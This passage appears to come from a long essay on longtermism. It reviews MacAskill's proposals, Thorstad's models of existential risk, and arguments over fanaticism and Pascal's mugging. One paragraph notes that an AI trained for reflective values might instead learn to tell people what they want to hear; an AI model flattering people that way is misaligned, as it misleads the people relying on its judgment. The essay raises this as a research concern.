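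Work on survival also appeals to people who reject longtermism. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. MacAskill concludes that survival work will attract money even without longtermists, so they can do more good elsewhere. But anyone unsure about longtermism also has a reason to prefer survival work, because it would be valuable even if longtermism were false.

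Moorhouse said in the forum discussion that longtermism is rarely decisive when he chooses among Forethought's topics, because all of them could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That is plausible for preventing a dictatorship, but much less so for deciding how distant galaxies are used. The high stakes in his and MacAskill's argument come largely from those galaxies.

Another participant, Rafael, asked why we should aim at a narrow target we will probably miss, when we could look for very good futures that are easier to reach. Moorhouse agreed that it could be a mistake to centralise power and hope that whoever held it would choose well. He hopes that aiming for the best futures and making steady improvements will involve similar actions in practice. Rafael pointed out that they may not, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away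 from the ideal.

### Viatopia and the proposals

MacAskill's goal is viatopia, a state in which society can guide itself towards a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He doesn't want anyone to choose an ideal society now and build it, because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and some earlier attempts at utopia had a narrow vision of the ideal. Such a society would probably have very little existential risk and many flourishing moral viewpoints, keep many possible futures open, and make its major decisions through careful reflection.

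*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) summarises the series' practical proposals. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who now works for Forethought, guesses that only about ten people work specifically on making a nearly best future more likely.

Of the proposals, preventing autocracy has the broadest appeal. It includes making it harder to use AI to stage a coup, protecting existing democracies, and blocking sales of advanced chips to autocracies. Many people already worry about autocracy, but MacAskill thinks very few work on AI-assisted military coups. Success would help people alive today and leave more moral views represented when the biggest decisions are made.

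MacAskill also wants developers to give AI good, reflective values and to make it accept correction. Then if people lost control, the AI might still create a good future, and if they kept control, it could help them think before they made anything permanent. Such an AI may be difficult to train. Moorhouse noted that skills are much easier to train when there are plenty of undisputed right answers, which moral reasoning lacks. The AI might instead learn to tell people what they want to hear.

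The proposals for space include preventing early land grabs and reserving some resources for especially valuable purposes. Countries will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and their decision could set a precedent for other star systems. Moorhouse doesn't expect binding treaties on space to hold, though he thinks governments have other ways to influence what happens there. A related proposal would put expiry dates on some international agreements, so that the United States and China can't have AI enforce their present priorities for ever.

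Expiry dates might also suit the rights of digital minds. Denying digital minds any protection could be a lasting mistake, and so could giving them full votes. Limited protections that later generations could extend would reduce both risks, provided those generations were willing to extend them.

Slowing AI development would give people more time for all of this, but the forum participants disagreed about when to do it. One thought a pause might be ten times as useful once AI was capable enough to help solve these problems. Another replied that an early pause could make later ones easier. They also expected AI to be worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at coding, because developers train it on tasks where feedback is quick and easy to get. If so, the AI we waited for would help much more with developing technology than with deciding how to use it.

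## Does the payoff depend on later risks staying low?

A civilisation that survives this century could still destroy itself in the next. If that is likely, saving it now may gain only a few more centuries, not the vast future in Greaves and MacAskill's calculations. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that people who think existential risk is very high therefore have less reason than they suppose to consider reducing it overwhelmingly important.

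### The simple model

Thorstad begins with a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction.

The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future, F, is therefore

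F = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Let F be the expected value of the future, v the value of a century we survive, and r the risk each century that we don't. If we survive this century, we gain v and then face a future worth F again, because the risk hasn't changed. So F = (1 − r)(v + F), which gives F = v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth 4v if the risk is 20% a century, and 999v if it is 0.1%.

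Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and doesn't change later risks. Our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If we survive, we get this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The project therefore adds fr × v/r = fv in expected value.

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. The first project is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the world it saves would last only a tenth as long on average. Even a project that removed this century's risk completely would gain only v, the value of one century. That would be a great achievement, but a project that cut the risk by a trillionth would gain only a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

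He changes the model in several ways that might be expected to make the payoff much larger. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5v. Growth helps far more when risk is low. With the faster growth and a risk of 0.2% a century, the same proportional cut gains nearly 50,000v. If value stays constant and risk is 20% a century, cutting risk by a tenth in every century gains only about 0.56v, and cutting it by 90% in every century gains 45v.

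### The time of perils

Assuming that risk will fall is the change that works. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who coined the name, imagined that many civilisations invent the means to destroy themselves, and that some learn to control those means in time while others perish.

A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth far more if risk falls in later centuries. If v is the value of one century and risk stays at 20% forever, surviving this century is worth 5v, counting this century, so the project is worth 0.1v. If risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, surviving is worth 10,000v and the same project is worth 200v, or 2,000 times as much.

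Thorstad's formula gives the following gains for this project, depending on how many centuries the danger lasts and how low the risk is afterwards.

| Later risk per century | 1 century of peril | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Thorstad concludes that high risk is compatible with an astronomical payoff only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. A fall from 20% to 1% a century isn't nearly enough. Expecting safety in 5,000 years doesn't help much either, because at 20% a century humanity would almost certainly not survive that long.

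If both conditions hold, a high risk today makes the work more valuable again. When the danger lasts one century, removing a tenth of a 20% risk gains ten times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk. When it lasts five centuries, the gain increases with the risk up to 20% a century and then falls, because we become too unlikely to survive the remaining centuries.

### Why would risk fall?

People who think risk is high usually blame new technology. Later technology will presumably be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect it to be less dangerous, and Thorstad considers three.

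Sagan and Ord think humanity has become powerful faster than it has become wise, and that its wisdom may catch up. Thorstad objects that neither explains what becoming wiser would involve or why it would reduce risk so much. A world government, for instance, would care about everyone and not just one country's citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so preventing extinction would be at most twenty times as important to a world government as it is to each of them, and risk has to fall about 2,000-fold. This seems a little unfair to world government, which would also remove some of the causes of danger, such as arms races. Thorstad's doubt that governments will come to care much more about the future is more convincing. They can appoint commissioners for future generations, but voters will probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

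The second reason is economic growth. As people become richer, another car or holiday matters less to them, and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. They should therefore spend a larger share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution follows a similar pattern, called an environmental Kuznets curve, rising while a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in a 2020 paper. In his model, risk rises as people consume more and falls as they produce more safety. If they divide their work between the two in the best way, and safety measures are effective enough, risk can fall towards zero so quickly that humanity has a real chance of lasting billions of years.

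Thorstad considers this probably the best of the three arguments, but most pessimists worry about engineered diseases and misaligned AI, which come from technology rather than consumption. Better technology also helps safety work, but sometimes brings dangers of its own. A machine that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, which is why Ord opposes developing such machines now. Countries may also fail to divide their resources in the best way, because each would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone, and most of the people it would protect can't vote yet.

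The third reason is that people may settle space, and an asteroid is very unlikely to destroy both Earth and Mars in the same century. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6, so removing every natural danger would hardly change the total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would defeat a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, but they are probably many centuries away. In an ordinary pandemic, a Mars colony might help more than Thorstad allows, since the journey takes months and the colonists could refuse to let anyone land, though it would help much less against a weapon designed to reach them.

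### Could AI end the danger?

Advanced AI might lower risk faster than any of these. A superintelligence that shared our aims could look for dangerous pathogens, enforce bans on weapons and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online essay replying to Thorstad, suggests that a benign superintelligence with sole control of the world might neutralise the other existential risks.

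The essay also argues that the danger from superintelligence won't recur every century, because superintelligence is either impossible or will arrive once, and we will survive that or not. This is a good objection to treating AI risk as constant, but it doesn't raise the payoff much by itself. If AI accounts for half of a 20% risk this century and never threatens us again, later centuries still each carry a 10% risk, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.2v instead of 0.1v. The payoff becomes astronomical only if AI also removes most of the other dangers.

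Thorstad leaves this argument aside, saying in a footnote that it depends on conceptual and empirical questions about AI that are hard to address within one paper. That is a reasonable limit, but it means he has argued only against the view that the time of perils will end without help from AI. Someone who expects superintelligence in the next few decades can accept everything he says about wisdom, growth and space and still believe that risk will soon fall.

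They would have to believe a lot about superintelligence, though. An average risk of 0.01% a century requires protection that lasts about a million years. The research on lock-in suggests that AI could make this feasible if one institution is dominant or the main powers agree, and if the AI's goals don't change. If we survived the arrival of advanced AI but ended up with many competing systems, each able to design new weapons, later centuries might be no safer than this one.

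This also affects donors who don't work on AI. If only AI can reduce risk far enough and soon enough, then a vaccine stockpile has an astronomical payoff only because it might keep us alive until AI makes us safe.

### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad applies similar reasoning to well-known estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which the journal *Ethics* published a year later as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

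Thorstad's first complaint is about how people describe the size of a reduction in risk. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, making extinction less likely by one in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. But humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row for all those people to live. If each century is equally dangerous, even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. A reduction that sounds tiny could therefore require an enormous drop in the risk per century, including in many centuries we can hardly influence.

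That is true if risk is constant. But suppose surviving this century would give us a 1% chance of becoming permanently safe. Then raising our chance of surviving it by one in a million would raise our chance of a very long future by one in 100 million, without anyone having to reduce the risk in the millionth century.

The second alleged mistake is to study one danger as if there were no others. Thorstad's example is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on pandemics, from which Greaves and MacAskill take their $250 billion programme. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that, unless a pandemic prevents it, ten billion people will live on Earth at any time for a million years. Thorstad first adds a constant total risk of 20% a century, then also assumes that the spending reduces the danger only in this century. The table gives the cost of saving one year of life.

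| Method of estimating pandemic risk | Original estimate | With 20% total risk | Also limited to this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.125–$5 | $50–$200 | $250–$1,000 |
| Second | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Third | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, which is less than every figure in the last column. Greaves and MacAskill relied only on the second and third methods, which have the highest costs. Even with a total risk of 1% a century, the last column shows a cost per year of life of $3,000 to $150,000 for the second method and $1,800 to $5,000 for the third.

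The correction depends on the background risk never falling. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.01% afterwards, the third method would give about $28 to $79, close to the original estimate, even with the spending limited to this century. So Thorstad is right that anyone quoting the original figures should state their assumptions about later risks, but his own figures also depend on such an assumption.

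The third alleged mistake is to confuse the number of people a place could support with the number likely to live there. Women in most rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, and demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. At 1.8, the figure would be about 30 billion. By contrast, MacAskill has used an illustration with 50 million billion people.

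Some people reply that groups with large families will come to make up most of the population. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups as well, and that children don't reliably copy their parents' family size. He also doubts that technology will raise birth rates, because they fell even as washing machines and shorter working hours made it easier to raise children. These answers are sensible for the next century or two but much weaker for the next thousand centuries, and they don't apply to digital minds, which could multiply by copying. Thorstad accepts that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer than people to filling the available space. If so, he adds, longtermists might have to put the safety of digital populations ahead of human welfare, an implication he leaves readers to judge.

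### A modest chance of safety

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that Thorstad's points reduce the value of preventing extinction, but argues that they don't reduce it nearly enough. If there is a 10% chance that a civilisation can ever bring its risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that we would avoid every other disaster until then, preventing a catastrophe becomes 100 times less valuable. An initial estimate of 10^30 future people would still leave 10^28. Similarly, if there is a 99% chance that the population will shrink and a 1% chance that it will fill the available space, the expected number of people falls only by a factor of 100.

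The same arithmetic works in Thorstad's own model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that risk per century falls from 20% to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance, and the total is 21 times what it would be if risk were certain to stay at 20%. If the later risk were instead one in a million per century, the 1% chance would contribute 200v.

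So calling the time of perils unlikely isn't enough to dismiss it. But even a probability of 1% needs support, particularly when the claim is that a danger now rising will fall a thousandfold and stay low. Thorstad's critics mostly rely on AI for that support, which makes their case less persuasive to people who don't expect superintelligence. And when the expected payoff comes almost entirely from one unlikely possibility, it matters whether small chances of vast outcomes should decide what we do.

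The simple average can also be misleading, for the reason Trammell gave about which worlds get saved. Suppose that, of MacAskill's two equally likely worlds, the badly run one keeps its 38% risk in every century, while the risk in the well-run one falls from 2% to 0.01% after this century. The average risk this century is then 20%, and the chance of later safety is 50%. If we treated these figures as independent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would seem to gain about 100v. The actual gain is about 10v, because a badly run world that we saved would probably soon have another catastrophe.

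### Varying risk and value together

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the simple model so that risk and value can change from year to year and a project's effects can last for different lengths of time. In one example, the annual risk of extinction is 0.2229% for the first century, or 20% over the whole century, and 0.01% after that. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

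The next table shows the gain from a much smaller project, which cuts the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. The figures are again in years of a world like today's. "Levelling off" means value rises slowly, then quickly, then stops at a high limit.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
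| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two periods of peril | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

A time of perils makes the project about 18 times as valuable if every year is worth the same, but about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows with the cube of time, as it might while a civilisation spread through space in all directions. A second dangerous period, perhaps caused by a technology nobody has thought of yet, reduces the payoff by only about a fifth. This is encouraging for longtermists, because risk doesn't have to stay low without interruption. A long series of such periods would reduce the payoff more.

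Making a project's effects last longer has diminishing returns. In a time of perils with constant value, extending them from one year to 50 multiplies the gain by 50, but extending them from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies it by only another 3.5. Muñoz Morán suspects that effects rarely last more than 50 years, since governments and technologies change.

The largest figure in the table is about 100 million times the smallest. The report gives no probabilities for the combinations, so it has no overall estimate. But anyone who gave a 1% chance to a time of perils with cubic growth would get 546 years from that possibility alone, three times the highest figure in the row for constant risk.

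### When later events cancel our influence

Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* starts from a slightly different worry. Even if we keep humanity alive for the next thousand years, some later event could make our success irrelevant. Humanity might die out anyway, or another civilisation might have arisen in its place if we had failed. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events", and in his model the chance that one will happen in any given year is a constant, r.

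Thorstad sets out a simplified version in which the only such event is extinction. A donor can give $1 million to one of two projects. The first will certainly produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. The second makes humanity very slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years. After that, people settle space in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Earth produces about 6 billion QALYs a year, and each star they reach adds 300 million.

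The second project has the higher expected value if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. The threshold is this high even though, on these figures, $1 million raises our chance of survival by only about one in 50 trillion. Settling space accounts for nearly all the value. If it were worth nothing, the same formula would give a threshold of roughly one in 100 million a year.

Thorstad thinks settlers would stop to build up each new colony before moving on. If each step of five light years took them a thousand years, they would spread at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the threshold would fall to about 0.145% a century. Most longtermists estimate a far higher risk for this century, but the relevant risk is the one a thousand years from now and later.

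Nobody knows what that risk will be, and this uncertainty favours the longtermist project. A civilisation that lasts ten times as long reaches about a thousand times as many stars and keeps them for ten times as long, so it has about 10,000 times the total value. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is ten times the first threshold and a 1% chance that it is a tenth of the threshold. The longtermist project then has about 100 times the expected value of the other project. A reader commenting on *Extinction risk and longtermism* prefers Tarsney's paper to Thorstad's for this reason, since Tarsney accounts for uncertainty about r. But nearly all of the longtermist project's expected value in this example comes from the 1% chance, so a donor may be relying heavily on an unlikely outcome.

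### If the catastrophe isn't extinction

All of these models treat catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value afterwards. Thorstad says including other catastrophes would have interesting consequences, but wouldn't make preventing existential risk more important. Muñoz Morán lists partial catastrophes and futures worse than nothing as subjects for later work.

They matter a great deal for AI, because the simple model either assigns zero value to a misaligned AI's civilisation and a permanent dictatorship or leaves them out.

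Such a dictatorship could also be much safer from extinction than a free society. Suppose a free world would face a 20% risk of extinction in every century, while a dictatorship protected by AI would face a 0.01% risk in each century after this one. Suppose also that each century of dictatorship would be as bad as a free century is good. If we get through this century, the expected value of the future is then 5v in the free world and −10,000v under the dictatorship. Shifting one percentage point of probability from extinction to a free world gains 0.05v, while shifting one point from dictatorship to a free world gains about 100v, roughly 2,000 times as much.

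In this example, someone who agrees with Thorstad that free societies will always be in danger has little reason to prioritize preventing extinction, but a very strong reason to prevent a stable tyranny. They could avoid that conclusion only by doubting that AI could keep any society safe for so long, whoever was in charge.

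## Should a small chance of a vast outcome decide what we do?

A 1% chance that existential risk will soon fall permanently can account for nearly all the expected value of preventing extinction. If the future is large enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance can do the same. Many people who trust expected value at ordinary odds stop trusting it somewhere between those two probabilities.

### Pascal's mugging

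In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him many times its value the next day. Pascal answers that the more the mugger promises, the less likely the mugger is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. At Pascal's odds, that offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet.

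Pascal could have refused the mugger by insisting that his doubts grow as fast as the promised reward, or by pointing out that some other stranger might reward him just as richly for keeping his money. But these replies don't help when there is real evidence for a tiny chance of a vast outcome. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic.

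Pascal's problem comes from a principle called fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the claim that, for any modest benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite benefit so large that having that probability of getting it, and otherwise getting nothing, is better than having the modest benefit for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to accept this. If the chance is one in a trillion, for example, they have to prefer the gamble whenever the prize is worth more than a trillion times the sure benefit.

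### Which probability is tiny?

People who compare AI safety work to the mugging may be thinking of either of two probabilities. One is the chance of an AI catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill said in 2021 that experts tended to put this at 1% to 10%, and nobody would call it fanatical to worry about a 1% chance of dying in an operation. The other is the chance that a particular donor or researcher prevents the catastrophe. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, so a $10,000 gift lowers it by about one in ten billion.

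Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. Their main answer is that the probabilities facing society as a whole aren't tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet. The billion-dollar AI programme has ten times that chance of preventing a catastrophe. They are less sure about individuals. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, which is still ten times an individual donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe. People may also have other reasons for wearing seat belts on short trips.

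This answer works better for AI than for their other examples. Their $250 billion pandemic programme lowers the risk of extinction by only 1 in 2.2 million, which is less than the cyclist's risk. The answer also leaves out the chance that a vast future would follow. If people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the Solar System, the AI programme has only about a one-in-100-million chance of making the difference between that future and a catastrophe. Society could avoid relying on such odds by counting only futures on Earth. On the restricted estimate, work on AI would still beat bednets by 4,000 to 1, but the astronomical margins would be gone.

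Individual donors can reply that 100,000 gifts of $10,000 add up to the billion dollars. If each donor ignored their own share because it was too small, nobody would fund a programme that all of them thought worthwhile. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* similarly compares such work to voting. This is a good reason to judge the programme as a whole, but it doesn't help justify a programme whose total chance of success is also tiny.

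### The price of refusing

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks, because a series of trades that each seem good can lead to it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives him ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The man makes 50,000 such trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

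He has to be reckless, timid or inconsistent. If he accepts every trade and thinks the last ticket is better than the first, he is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical. If he refuses some trade no matter how large the prize becomes, he is timid. If he says that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first, he is inconsistent, because "better than" no longer puts his options in order.

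Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose a timid person thinks this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. They then change the raffle in steps. After the first step, it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. If it saves anyone, it almost certainly saves ten times as many people as before, and at worst it saves one fewer. The second step raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 steps, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, the timid person was wrong. To avoid this conclusion, they have to say that at some step a 0.1% chance of losing one more life outweighs a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people.

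Another of their arguments concerns places we can't affect. Suppose a timid person thinks that a 10.1% chance of a million happy lives is at least as good as a 10% chance of any larger number. Suppose also that, whatever we do, there is a 10% chance that a distant galaxy contains a million happy people. We can choose one of two projects on Earth.

| | Galaxy inhabited (10%) | Galaxy empty, first project works (0.1%) | Otherwise (89.9%) |
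|---|---|---|---|
| First project: total lives | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Second project: total lives | 1 million + 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |

The second project has 100 times the chance of creating a million times as many people. But the timid person compares the totals, a 10.1% chance of a million lives against a 10% chance of a larger number, and won't call the second project better. It seems very strange that people in a galaxy we will never reach could matter so much to this choice.

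### Russell's criticism

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, agrees that this is strange but shows that the principle behind the argument leads to a contradiction. The principle is that if something far away is the same whichever option we choose, it doesn't affect which option is better.

Russell imagines a "good lottery" in which we toss a coin until it lands heads, then create 2 happy lives if that took one toss, 4 if it took two, 8 if it took three, and so on. A slightly worse lottery has the same odds but creates one fewer life in every outcome. The principle implies that running the good lottery both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running the worse one in both places.

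One extra coin toss can link the two worse lotteries. If it lands heads, the lottery here creates one life, and the distant one creates one fewer than twice the number the good lottery would have created. If it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right odds, because half the time it creates one life, a quarter of the time three, and so on. But together they always create twice as many lives as the good lottery, the same total as two linked copies of the good lottery. So one pair is supposed to be better than the other, although the totals are the same however the coins land.

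A defender of fanaticism can limit the principle to lotteries with finitely many outcomes, where this contradiction doesn't arise and the argument from the distant galaxy still works. Russell asks what would justify the limit, since the reason for ignoring distant galaxies doesn't depend on how many outcomes a lottery has. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His criticism also doesn't apply to the raffle argument, which doesn't involve anything far away.

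### Thresholds, limits and dominance

The simplest way to reject fanaticism is to ignore any outcome less likely than some threshold, such as one in a million. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that any outcome can fall below a threshold if we describe it finely enough. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of tiny chances of each of the countless ways those years could go. They suggest a better version, in which we ignore only the extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold.

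This still makes a tiny change in probability matter far too much. Someone following the rule would choose a slightly more than one-in-a-million chance of saving one person over a slightly less than one-in-a-million chance of saving everybody alive. Our intuitions about small probabilities are also a poor guide to where to set the threshold. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

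The effect on AI work depends on what we apply the threshold to. A donor who applies it to the difference she makes will ignore a one in ten billion chance of making that difference. If she applies it to how the world might turn out, she may think humanity has an 80% chance of surviving without her gift and very slightly more with it. The probability of survival is far above any sensible threshold, so her gift keeps its value, although she would have to ignore the largest and least likely futures. The second method seems better suited to an altruist, who presumably cares more about what happens to the world than about her own part in it.

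Someone could instead hold that value has an upper limit, so that when a chance is small enough, no outcome is good enough to justify pursuing it. The drawback, as in the distant galaxy example, is that if enough good things had already happened elsewhere to bring the universe close to the limit, even a great improvement in the lives of the world's poorest people would count for almost nothing.

A limit on how much an outcome can count would have to be remarkably low to defeat the case for AI work at the level of society. A billion dollars spent on bednets saves about 250,000 lives. If the same sum spent on AI work has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing the loss of the future, it does as much good if that loss is as bad as losing 25 billion lives, only about three times the number of people alive today. The 1-in-100,000 figure could be much too high, but then the problem would be a bad estimate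 rather than fanaticism.

Tarsney has proposed a more permissive rule based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Under Tarsney's rule, we may choose any option except a dominated one. Saving one person for certain isn't dominated by a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a vast number, because it is more likely to save at least one. So far, the rule permits us to refuse the gamble.

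The answer changes once we include everything else in the universe, about which we know very little. For any given level of total value, saving one person for certain brings the universe up to that level only if it would otherwise have fallen short by no more than one life. The gamble can make up a much larger shortfall, but pays off only one time in a billion. If our uncertainty is spread widely enough, a shortfall of one life or less is more than a billion times less likely than a shortfall of any size. The gamble then gives every level a better chance of being reached than saving one person does, so we have to take it. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for this at odds of one in a billion, and probably at much longer odds. Society's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is well within that range. A $10,000 donor's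 chance is one in ten billion, so the rule might leave her free to buy bednets.

Wilkinson objects that the rule can require choices we know we would reconsider. Wilkinson's own example is research into the ancient Indus Valley, but suppose instead that astronomers could work out exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains. Whatever they found, the rule would no longer require us to take the gamble, because the uncertainty that made it dominant would be gone. Yet until they finish, the rule requires us to take it. Wilkinson thinks this is so irrational that we should accept fanaticism instead.

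Russell replies that fanatics have the same problem. They have to value some lotteries more highly than any prize those lotteries can pay, because there is always a small chance of something far better. If a fanatic is offered two such lotteries, she should choose the one with slightly better prizes. But she knows in advance that, whatever it pays, she will wish she had the other lottery instead. Wilkinson's objection therefore can't show that fanaticism is the more rational view. Tarsney (2023) nevertheless argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable if we try to satisfy them in every case.

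Greaves and MacAskill take much the same view of the drawbacks, and tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't undermine strong longtermism. That seems reasonable for a government deciding whether to fund AI safety, because its chance of success isn't small enough for most of these theories to matter. The arguments are much less settled for a donor who wants to justify her donation by her own one-in-ten-billion chance of success.

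### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

A person can accept long odds in principle and still dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. We start with the value of the worst outcome, then add the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by an adjusted probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might adjust probabilities by squaring them.

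The clinic that saves 10 lives for certain is still worth 10 lives. The vaccine programme has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise saves none. Squaring 1% gives 0.01%, so the programme is worth 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.2 lives, down from 20. This theory doesn't rule out fanaticism, though. If the programme had the same 1% chance of saving more than 100,000 lives, the cautious person should choose it over the clinic.

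Greaves and MacAskill think risk aversion strengthens their case, because longtermist projects are mostly attempts to prevent catastrophes. Their reasoning works if extinction is the worst possible outcome, but a long future full of misery could be worse. For this reason, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that a sufficiently risk-averse person could prefer extinction.

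In the earlier example, good futures are worth 100 and are fifteen times as likely as terrible ones. If a terrible future is worth −1,000 instead of −100, the expected value of surviving is about 31. If we square the probability of a good future, the value becomes −1,000 + (15/16)² × 1,100, or about −33, and extinction looks better. This result depends heavily on how bad the terrible future is. With the original −100, the cautious person would have to raise the probability to about the eleventh power to reach the same conclusion.

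Donors can change the probability of extinction, but they can't choose between certain survival and certain extinction. If a vaccine stockpile cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%, it still produces a gain of about 0.2 when we square the probabilities, but a loss of about 0.1 when we cube them. Opposing the stockpile therefore takes more caution than preferring certain extinction to certain survival.

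Someone cautious enough to oppose the stockpile would still do much better by shifting probability from the terrible future to the good one than by hastening extinction. With squared probabilities, a shift of one percentage point gains about 21, roughly 90 times as much as the stockpile. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for AI work that prevents cruel dictatorships or the mistreatment of digital minds, and weakens the case for work that only prevents extinction. Pettigrew leaves open whether his result counts against the longtermist's theory of value or against judging acts purely by their consequences.

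Another reply is that risk-weighting gives different advice depending on how we group our decisions. Imagine a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 lives or save 28. With squared probabilities it is worth −10 + 0.25 × 38 = −0.5, so the cautious person should refuse it. Two independent gambles like this are together worth 3.75, so she should accept the pair. Wilkinson notes that philosophers have raised this sort of objection to a whole family of decision theories. It is a real difficulty for Buchak's theory, but it does little to answer Pettigrew, because humanity has only one long-run future and no second gamble that could make up for a terrible outcome.

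### Small chances of vast suffering

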